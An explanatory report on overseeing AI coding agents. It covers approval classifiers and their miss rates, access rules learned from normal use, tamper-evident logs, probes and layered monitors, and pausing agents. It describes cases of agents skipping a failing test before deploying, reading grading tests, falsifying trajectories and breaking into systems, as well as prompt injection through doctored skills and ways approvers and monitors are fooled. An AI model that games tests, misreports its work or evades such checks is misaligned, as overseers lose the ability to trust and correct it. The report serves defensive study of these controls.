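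Users are more critical of larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests asking people about plans more often and about commands less, though a plan can't cover everything an agent might try when a step fails. Experienced users also seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent work. They turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

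### Automated approval in Claude Code and Codex

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's requests with a check by a second model. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and newer versions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works in stages:

1. The agent can read and search files, and edit them inside the project folder, without a check. Users can review and reverse those edits.
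2. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that answers only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking.
3. If the answer is "block", the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

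The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Anthropic also suspends users' broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. The classifier should never approve certain listed actions, including sending secrets or code to an outside party.

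The second look reduces false alarms but lets more misbehaviour through. In Anthropic's first published tests, it cut the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases of overeagerness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

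Codex's auto-review uses a separate agent to judge requests to leave the sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer also receives tool results, and it can look up missing facts (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. They warn that people have misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

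The published miss rates vary widely with the test:

| Test | Approver | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 routine ones | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: the commands shown to 1,053 testers | Auto mode | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research: artificial attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | Auto mode | 7% | Not reported |
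| OpenAI: artificial cases of overeagerness | Auto-review | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: deliberately vague requests | Auto mode | 81% | 19.8% |

The outlier comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an April version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the target, extent or risk of the action was unclear. The researchers judged 253 actions, of which only 160 were of a kind that reaches the classifier, and it missed 70% of the dangerous ones among those 160. Everyday requests are rarely so vague, but the result shows how much the approver depends on clear instructions from the user.

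*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) found the same weakness in tests of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. Of 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. When the researchers reran the tasks with the rules written out, none of the agents proposed an out-of-bounds action. An organisation with clear rules may therefore prevent more misbehaviour by writing them down than by using a better approver.

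Approvers also have trouble with harm that isn't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary files, which deletes the source code in a project where someone has changed the script behind it. In the paper's test of such hidden harm, 62.7% of tasks ended badly with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval.

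The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment, shows an approver what changed, and restores the previous state if the approver refuses. Caper can't retrieve data that has left the machine, so it runs commands with the network off. With Caper, 7.8% of tasks ended badly. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so auto mode's result may not match the commercial product's.

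In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded when Claude models ran without permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. Auto-review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

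Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users may have picked different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

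### Learning the rules from normal use

AgentGuardian, which Abaev and colleagues built, learns access rules from recordings, so nobody has to write them all. During a trial period, people use the agent normally while the system records its tool calls. It identifies which tools follow which, groups similar inputs and turns each group into a pattern, such as "files in this folder that end in 2025". It also records normal working hours and processing times. After the trial, a tool call that arrives out of order or fits no pattern raises an alert, and the system can stop the agent. This would catch the export-then-email leak if that sequence had never occurred in the trial.

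The researchers tested it on a research assistant and an IT support agent, using 60 harmless runs of each for training. It caught 18 of 20 bad runs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless ones. With so few bad runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%.

The method assumes that nothing goes wrong in the trial period. If the shop's developers let the agent read every file and skip failed checks during the trial, the rules would permit both. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare behaviour, which would exclude a one-off lapse but not repeated misbehaviour.

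The rules can also allow more than the behaviour they were derived from. With only ten training runs, the system produced patterns that accepted any text. Abaev and colleagues describe their paper's sample rule as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern also matches any text file whose path contains no spaces. Someone who knows what the agent is for therefore has to read the rules before they take effect.

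### What tight permissions cost

Stricter controls block more legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) describes another system for checking agents' actions and reports a test of it on 50 ordinary development tasks, such as writing files and installing software. The default settings blocked none of the tasks, and the strictest settings blocked 18. Most of those blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text, which mistook normal file changes and emails for attacks.

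Sandboxes also need upkeep. Someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network fail until access is set up. Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt new features early may differ in other ways.

Controls that get in the way can also leave an organisation less safe, because people remove them. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

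OpenAI advises making routine work easy inside the sandbox and keeping exceptions narrow. The shop could let its agent run the login tests freely but require approval to run any other program.

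## What has to be recorded to reconstruct an agent's actions?

Even a tightly restricted agent can release a faulty login page. To work out how it happened, someone needs a log that connects each action to the person who asked for the work and to what the agent had read beforehand. Software that the agent doesn't control should record at least part of this log.

### What a useful record holds

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things about each action:

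- the action the model proposed, with its arguments
- the rules that checked it, their version and their verdict
- any human approval, including who gave it and the exact request they saw
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the material the agent had read, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one
- the versions of the agent's software and tools
- for delegated work, which agent asked for it and how much authority it passed on

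Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* adds the user's instructions and the permissions behind each tool call. The log needs to show the permissions in force at the time of the call, because a least-privilege policy doesn't prove that the agent had least privilege on the day of the incident (Goli, 2026, *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*). It should also include the model's version, since a company may change models between the incident and the investigation.

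An approval record needs to show exactly what was approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that promises a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a journalist, and the agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. The firm's policy also requires a separate server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment, but the server issued none. The click shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under someone's account, not that anyone approved sending this document to this person.

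### A sample log

Suppose the online shop's developer asks the coding agent to repair the login page, and shortly after the release customers find that the site logs them out as soon as they log in. The log might look like this, though each entry would also hold the developer's identity, the task number and the versions of the model and harness.

| No. | Time | Who acted | Action and arguments | Result | Permission used |
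|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Developer | Asks the main agent to fix the login bug and deploy once all tests pass | Task 118 opens | Developer's account |
| 2 | 10:05 | Main agent | Asks a sub-agent to look up the error message | Task 118.1 opens under task 118 | Delegation |
| 3 | 10:06 | Sub-agent | Reads a documentation page (copy saved) | Recommends a session length of 0 | Reading two documentation sites |
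| 4 | 10:09 | Main agent | Changes the session length from 30 to 0 | Login file saved | Editing login code |
| 5 | 10:11 | Main agent | Runs all 42 login tests | 41 pass, 1 fails | Running tests |
| 6 | 10:12 | Main agent | Runs the tests without the one that failed | 41 pass | Running tests |
| 7 | 10:13 | Developer | Approves a request that reads "Tests passed. Deploy?" | Grant for this build, valid for ten minutes | Developer's account |
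| 8 | 10:14 | Main agent | Deploys the build | Live site moves from release 881 to 882 | Grant from entry 7 |

The fault entered the code in entry 4, on the sub-agent's advice. The saved page describes an older version of the shop's software, in which 0 meant "no time limit". In the current version, 0 means "expire immediately", so the sub-agent made an honest error.

The error reached customers because the main agent left out the test that had caught the problem (entry 6), even though the developer had asked for a release once all the tests passed. The developer approved the release, but the approval request didn't mention the missing test. The main agent therefore caused the faulty deployment, and the shop should also fix its deployment tool, which accepted an incomplete test run.

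A less detailed log could lead to a different conclusion. Without the arguments in entry 6, an investigator would see only that tests failed and then passed, as they would after a successful repair. Without the saved page, nobody could tell whether it was an outdated manual or a prompt injection. Without the wording of the request in entry 7, the developer would seem to have approved a release that had failed a test.

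### Why ordinary logs fall short

The shop's existing deployment log might record all this in one line, as a successful deployment of release 882 by the developer's account at 10:14. That line is accurate but nearly useless for reconstructing what the agent did. Ordinary application logs exist mainly to show whether software is working, so they record errors, response times and completed requests. If an agent with valid credentials does something harmful, the log records it as a completed request. Microsoft warns that uptime and error rates are poor indicators of whether an AI system is behaving well.

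Agents also make it harder to tell which task an action belonged to. Suppose the developer has one agent repairing the login page and updating prices at the same time. Both tasks read files, call sub-agents and deploy, all under the same account. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary records can't separate such tasks in general. If no field identifies the task, the records are the same whichever task an action belonged to. With six actions and two tasks, the log is consistent with all 2⁶, or 64, possible assignments.

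Engineers often use traces, identifiers that link a request to the further requests it sets off. Traces record what caused each request, but to assign responsibility, investigators need to know who authorized it. An agent that retries a failed step or starts a sub-agent on another system may begin a new trace, even though it is still working for the same person on the same task.

### Following a task through sub-agents

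Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools. When someone delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier and ties it to that person's authenticated account. It adds the identifier to the record of every tool call. A sub-agent gets its own identifier along with its parent task's, so an investigator can trace its actions back to the person. The gateway also translates each tool's vocabulary into a few common verbs, such as "read", "write" and "share". If it can't match a call to a task, it marks the call as unknown instead of assigning it to a likely one.

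A simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents compared the gateway with existing methods. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a task's actions when the agent worked across several systems at once, and 4% when it kept retrying. A method that also used times, accounts and tools recovered all of them in the median case. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about how badly that method did in harder cases, so the gateway's advantage over good current practice is uncertain. The gateway's perfect score is guaranteed by its design, since it writes the right answer into every record.

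In a small test with real tool calls, the gateway added little storage or delay. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and 95% of calls took less than 0.3 milliseconds longer. Mishra and Sharad expect both figures to rise in large deployments.

The design has two important gaps. It doesn't record calls that bypass the gateway, although an unexpected lack of records from a tool may be a clue. It also leaves out the content of prompts and documents, so in the login case it would link the deployment to the developer's request but wouldn't show the outdated advice.

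A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, would have each system that handles a request write its own record and pass information about the task to the next system. An independent log would be optional.

### Records the agent doesn't write

An agent's own harness normally records its trajectory, in which nothing finer than a single action appears. If the agent runs a script, the trajectory shows the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened. A trajectory can also be partly false, as were some that Wijk and colleagues examined after the Hugging Face break-in.

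*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records activity from outside the agent. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs system calls from the agent and every program the agent starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

They illustrate the difference with a doctored skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The instructions tell the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The trajectory shows this as one command that finished without an error. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private key and connected to an outside server.

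AgentSpy's rules check whether an agent reads secrets, changes files outside the workspace, runs untrusted programs or gains privileges, or contacts unapproved sites. Bühler and colleagues ran five tasks with malicious skills, five times each, and the agent carried out the harmful instruction in 18 of the 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. All four misses involved the same attack, in which the script added an attacker's address to the project's list of places to send code. The agent never sent anything there, so the change looked like ordinary editing inside the workspace. A rule that checks one system call at a time will tend to miss a small change that becomes harmful only later.

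The study also found 88 combinations of model and task, across three models, in which all three runs passed every test. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as visiting an irrelevant website or exploring nearby folders. In six, the agent had read the test files used to grade it. The test results alone would not have revealed any of this.

Monitoring didn't slow the agent measurably in any of twelve comparisons. But each comparison had only ten runs per condition, and run times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up.

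An operating system's record can show that the agent connected to a remote database, but not necessarily what it requested, because such connections are usually encrypted. To see the request, an investigator needs the log of the service that received it. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments and the firm's mail gateway lists four. The gateway's log proves that the fourth email went out, but a person using the same account may have sent it. This is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

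| Record | Who writes it | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The agent's harness | Instructions, reasoning and tool calls | What scripts do after they start; falsified entries |
| System-call log | The operating system | Programs, files and network connections | Reasons, and what happens on remote services |
| Service log | The deployment tool, database or mail gateway | The request received and the change made | Activity elsewhere, and which task the request belonged to |

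To reconstruct the faulty deployment, an investigator would want the trajectory to see why the agent changed the session length, the system calls to see which tests really ran, and the deployment tool's log to see which build went live.

### How a log reveals tampering

Someone who can edit a log can remove the evidence against them. Most proposals for agent logs guard against this with hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible.

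In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. For the shop's log it works as follows:

1. The logging software combines a fixed starting value with entry 1 and calculates h₁.
2. It combines h₁ with entry 2 to get h₂, and continues in this way up to h₈.
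3. Later, someone changes entry 6 to read "Runs all 42 tests: 42 pass".
4. A checker recalculates the hashes from the start. The new hash for entry 6 doesn't match the stored h₆, so the checker reports a break there.

If the intruder replaces h₆ as well, entry 7 no longer matches it. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every hash from entry 6 to the end, which is easy for anyone with full control of the log. The shop therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't change it, such as storage that doesn't allow overwriting. A company that keeps both the log and the copy can still rewrite them together. Outsiders therefore still have to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

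To test how much each layer of protection adds, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events in ten places. A simple chain exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because there is no later entry to check it against. The next layer, which ends each batch of 100 entries with a combined hash, caught all ten of each. The researchers also publish the combined hashes on a public blockchain, which exposes a company that shows different versions of its log to different people. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have no third party they both trust.

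The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. An intruder can rewrite recent entries until the software publishes their batch, which takes up to 100 seconds at one event per second.

### What an unbroken chain does not prove

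A hash chain protects log entries, but it can't show that every action has an entry. If the harness had never recorded the second test run, the remaining seven entries would still form a valid chain.

Zhao proves that checking an agent's own log cannot always reveal a missing action, by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent took two actions, both authorised. In the second, it also took an unauthorised third action and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of checking it can tell them apart. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

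A claim about an agent is much easier to disprove than to prove. A single unapproved deployment refutes the claim that a person approves every deployment, as long as the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an organization needs a record of every deployment from a source that the agent and its operators can't alter. The simplest way to get one is to route all deployments through a single service and regularly compare its log with the agent's. If the organization has lost an hour of approval records, a deployment from that hour without a matching approval is an open question and shouldn't count as a violation.

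### Storage, secrets and retention

Basic records take up little space. At 512 bytes each, 10,000 events fill about five megabytes. Full copies of the files an agent reads and the output of its tools take up far more. There can also be so many operating-system calls that Bühler and colleagues left out frequent ones that named no file, program or site.

Sensitive data in a log is a bigger problem than the storage space the log needs. A tool call may contain a password, and its result may contain customer records, so an attacker who obtains a complete log gets both. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event and store them separately from the hash chain. Each event has its own key, so an auditor can be given keys to only the events they need. But the software derives those keys from a single key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains the batch key can read every event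 in the batch.

Encryption also lets the system delete sensitive material without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents and the decision on each action. After a set period, the system erases the encrypted contents and keeps the rest. An auditor can still confirm that the agent made a request at 10:12 and that the system allowed it, but can no longer read the details.

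Choosing how long to keep records is difficult, even apart from any legal minimum. Anthropic discovered a break-in by one of its agents about seven months after it happened, so a company that erased the contents of its records after 90 days would have lost the evidence. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and according to Goli, the agency responsible was not notified until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Goli suggests keeping fuller records for agents that can move money, change records or reach live systems than for one that summarises public documents. For a coding agent that can deploy code, keeping records for a year seems more sensible than a month.

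### Whether to keep the written reasoning

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's chain of thought out of their log. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it may expose private information or trade secrets, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to record it. Some providers return it only in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues note, so a customer may have nothing readable to keep.

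Those are good reasons to restrict access to the reasoning, but weak reasons to discard it. Wijk and colleagues relied on it to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. A list of commands would have shown the attack but not the reason for it.

In the login case, the reasoning before entry 6 might show that the agent thought the failing test was out of date, or that it knew the test was valid and wanted to finish anyway. The shop would respond differently to each. Written reasoning may not reflect why the model acted, so an investigator should treat it as the agent's own account of its reasons and rely on outside records for what it did.

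## How do monitors spot misbehaviour, and what happens when they do?

A log can show that the online shop's agent left out a failing test, but only if someone examines it, and agents produce far more logs than people can read. Anthropic's search for past incidents covered 481 million transcripts. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, compares that to reading *War and Peace* more than a million times, assuming only a couple of thousand tokens (words or parts of words) per transcript. So monitors do most of the reading, and people see what the monitors pass on.

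### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor checks each action against fixed rules, such as "no connections to unlisted sites". These checks are fast and need little computing power, and an alert can show exactly which rule the agent broke. But someone has to think of each rule in advance. If nobody wrote one about firewall logs, an agent can delete them without raising an alert.

A statistical monitor compares an agent's activity with a record of normal activity. Suppose the shop's agent opens 40 files in an average repair, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 10. If it opens 90 files in today's repair, its score is

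z = (90 − 40) / 10 = 5

or five standard deviations above normal, which is worth checking. This method can reveal problems that nobody predicted. It also flags harmless work that happens to be new, and it misses actions that are common in general but wrong for the task, such as deploying an untested change.

A second language model can judge whether an action makes sense for the task. It reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls, often along with the results and the chain of thought. If the task concerns a login page, it can recognise that deleting firewall logs is unrelated, even without a rule about logs. But it has to process much of the same text as the agent, which Goodfire considers too slow and expensive to do for every action. The model may also be misled by what it reads, as Anthropic's monitor was when it accepted an agent's view that the real internet was a simulation.

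Probes examine the model itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. Goodfire looked for a pattern that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Its researchers took simple artificial examples of computer code, averaged the activations for the examples with and without cheating, and subtracted one average from the other:

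w = (average with cheating) − (average without cheating)

In its simplest form, a probe then compares the activations at each new token, h, with this pattern. It multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in w and adds up the results:

s = w · h

A high s means the model's internal state resembles its state during cheating. The probe raises a flag when s passes a chosen threshold. To check what the signal meant, the researchers looked for the internet texts that produced it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests.

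*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* cautions that finding a readable signal inside a model doesn't prove that using that signal improves safety more than watching behaviour would. Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, which is some evidence that it does. Still, a probe gives a score without an explanation, and it needs access to the model's activations. The shop can't probe a model it rents from a developer over the internet, so it depends on the developer to run probes.

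A flag from a probe is also a poor reason to alert staff urgently. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models on three common tests, though its examples include a model merely reasoning about hidden tests. Staff would soon ignore an alarm that sounded that often, so it makes more sense for a flag to trigger a closer check.

### Why single actions are not enough

In the faulty login repair, a monitor judging each action separately would probably have found nothing wrong, because the agent had permission to run tests and to deploy. The problem is clear only when several log entries are read together: the instruction to deploy once all tests passed, the failure, the shorter test run and the release.

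When an agent works for days, a monitor has many more connections between earlier and later steps to check. An instruction from Monday morning may determine whether an action on Wednesday is acceptable, even if the agent's harness has since dropped that instruction from its notes. A monitor that reviews the whole trajectory therefore needs the original request, the limits the user set and what the agent has done since.

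Reviewing long trajectories takes a lot of compute. Some run to millions of tokens, which may be too long for the reviewing model to read at once. Suppose a monitor checks an eight-hour session every ten minutes and rereads it from the start each time. It makes 48 checks and reads 1 + 2 + … + 48 = 1,176 ten-minute stretches, about 25 times the length of the session.

To reduce that cost, a monitor can summarise each stretch of the agent's activity, then combine the summaries and judge the combined version. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a digest of research papers, reports that this kind of method helped weaker models detect sabotage by stronger agents. In complex scenarios, though, the weaker models rated a sabotaged run as more suspicious than a harmless one only 87% of the time. A summary can also leave out an important detail. "Ran the login tests, then deployed"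 accurately describes the shop's faulty release but doesn't mention the missing test.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents read the full interaction and passed suspicious cases to people, according to besthub.dev's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Monitor Frontier AI Agent Behavior*. The same review says OpenAI trains agents to call a reporting tool when they detect misbehaviour, which can help only if the agent recognises it.

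After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a system that uses cheap checks on everything and expensive ones on a small share. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) outlined the design in August, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out its layers in October:

- Layer 0 consists of probes, which check the model's activations at every token it produces.
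- Layer 1 is a model that reviews activity.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is a wider automated investigation.
- People then decide how to respond.

When one layer of monitoring finds a potential concern, the case moves to the next layer, which uses more computing power. The automated investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

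If the shop had such a system, a probe might react when the agent decided to leave out the failing test. The reviewing model could then compare that decision with the developer's instruction. An investigative agent could check the deployment log to see whether the change had gone live, and a wider investigation could show whether other agents had skipped tests too.

OpenAI reportedly also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. Without this sample, the later layers would receive only the activity the probes had flagged, and nobody would know what the probes were missing. If reviewers found 10 problems in the sample, they could estimate that all the unflagged activity contained about 200 (10 / 0.05). That estimate would be too low if the reviewers overlooked some problems.

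Sampling is better at revealing a repeated fault than a single event. If the probes miss k similar cases, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If reviewers check a random 5% of the trajectories that the probes didn't flag, the chance of including at least one missed case of misbehaviour is 5% if there is one such case, 51% if there are 14 and 95% if there are 59. The sample can also make up much of the review work. If the probes flagged 1,000 of 100,000 trajectories, a 5% sample of the rest would add 4,950 to review.

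OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. As of August, the company required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during testing or reinforcement learning (training by reward). It required monitoring for all tool use by Astra, a newer model that the company thought might have critical hacking abilities.

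The system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule was introduced, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised letting the hacking test continue after an alert.

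### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also described systems in which probes check everything and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Anthropic's probes use activations from all the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing, and check the user's input together with the model's output. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer and check only the input. Anthropic's test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google DeepMind's covered hacking.

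Both systems are meant to stop people from misusing a model, not to catch a model that misbehaves on its own. Neither addresses the possibility that training could teach a model to evade the probes. A monitor that reads only the input also can't detect an agent that receives a harmless request and then goes beyond it.

Anthropic has disclosed several checks for misbehaviour by agents themselves. It tested live monitors and a later review of reasoning on its four break-ins, and auto mode has a classifier. These checks resemble OpenAI's layered system more closely than the probes do. The comparison with Google DeepMind's design covers only misuse, so it can't show how well Google monitors its own agents.

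### Comparing several agents

Some misbehaviour involves several agents whose individual trajectories don't look suspicious. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a monitor for research computing clusters, where many scientists run jobs on the same machines and share storage. AEGIS is meant to catch agents that an attacker has taken over by prompt injection. Access controls alone may not stop such an agent, because it still has its user's valid credentials.

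AEGIS works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a profile of what its task needs. The profile lists the files, sites and tools the agent may use, limits its running time and memory, and restricts which projects and agents it may exchange data with. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description.
2. On each machine, a program records the agent's system calls for opening, reading and writing files, using the network and starting other programs. It sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second.
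3. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and grades any violation as minor, moderate, severe or critical.
4. It also maps which files all the agents on the cluster have used. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert.
5. AEGIS slows the agent down for a minor violation, and cuts off its access to shared files for a moderate one. It suspends the job for a severe violation, and for a critical one it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

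The researchers tried four kinds of attack on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The median delay was half a second, because they started each attack halfway between two checks. Checking every ten seconds would use less computing power but raise the median delay to five seconds.

AEGIS was also compared with other defences in a controlled simulation. A filter on outgoing data, an audit of file use and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. Statistical analysis applied to each agent separately caught none.

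In the coordinated attack, one agent left data in a shared location and another picked it up and sent it out. In the simulation, AEGIS missed this attack when the researchers switched off the comparison between agents. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack was visible only by comparing agents. That holds for the simulation, but on the real machine the attack also broke a rule about forbidden files, a violation that a check on one agent could have caught.

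Comparisons like this would also be useful outside research clusters. A map of who wrote and read what could have revealed the message board that agents used before the Hugging Face break-in.

The evidence for AEGIS is thin because the researchers designed all four attacks themselves. In the simulation, AEGIS caught one attack only with a list of known injection patterns that is off by default. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues note that the verifier can enforce only what the profile covers. AEGIS can compare agents only on a cluster where one organisation controls both the jobs and the monitoring.

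### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens, as auto mode does in Claude Code. Later review may come within a second of the action, as it does in AEGIS, or months afterwards.

| | Blocking monitor | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent waits for an answer | The agent keeps working |
| Cost | Every covered action needs a quick check | A thorough check can concentrate on a few cases |
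| A false alarm | Interrupts the work | Takes up a reviewer's time |
| Evidence available | What has happened so far | The outcome as well |
| Best possible result | The harm never happens | The harm stops early, and people find the cause |

False alarms matter more when a monitor blocks actions than when it reviews them later, because each block interrupts the agent. At the rates in Anthropic's early tests, auto mode's second check would cut interruptions from about 42 a day to two for an agent taking 500 harmless actions a day. A monitor that reviews actions later could send all 42 flagged actions to a more careful model without the user noticing.

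Later review can also use information that didn't exist when the agent acted. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes a method in which reasoning models search users' reactions in real conversations for subtle signs that something went wrong, even if the user didn't realise it. At the shop, a customer's complaint after the release about being logged out would be a clue of this kind.

A blocking monitor can focus on actions that could cause serious harm immediately, while later review looks for patterns across the other actions.

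### What happens after an alert

The first step is usually to pause the agent. OpenAI does this in its research systems with a central service. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the service, also called Control Room, connects all research jobs that run a model and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a monitor can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request.

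The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is back. A fault can therefore halt legitimate research but can't leave a dangerous job running unchecked.

Published response times measure different parts of the process:

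| System or event | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | From a violation to its detection, with checks every second | About 0.5 seconds |
| Control Room | From the decision to stop a job to the end of its output | Up to 35 seconds |
| OpenAI's monitors | From surfacing a concern to issuing an alert | Target of 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's responders | From the highest-priority alert to a pause, unless they show it is false | 30 minutes |
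| AISI's test series | From the security alert to the end of every run | Within an hour |

When people at OpenAI make the decision, the process could take about an hour even if everyone meets the targets, and Control Room accounts for only 35 seconds of it. In another case, 15 outside systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour. A monitor that could pause an agent directly could be much faster.

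Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. A script that is already running can keep running without the model, so responders may have to shut down the sandbox as well. They also need to revoke the agent's credentials, because a copied password keeps working after the agent has stopped. OpenAI's agents had stored Hugging Face credentials elsewhere, and pausing the agents would not have disabled those credentials.

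Responders should save the evidence before they clean up. At the shop, they would copy the trajectory, the system-call log, the deployment log and any temporary files the agent made. Suspending a job is often better than ending it, because ending it may erase the contents of the machine's memory. If the agent is still doing harm, though, they should stop it first.

The shop can then undo the faulty change by restoring release 881. It also has to check what happened while release 882 was live, because going back to the old code won't recover orders from customers who couldn't stay logged in.

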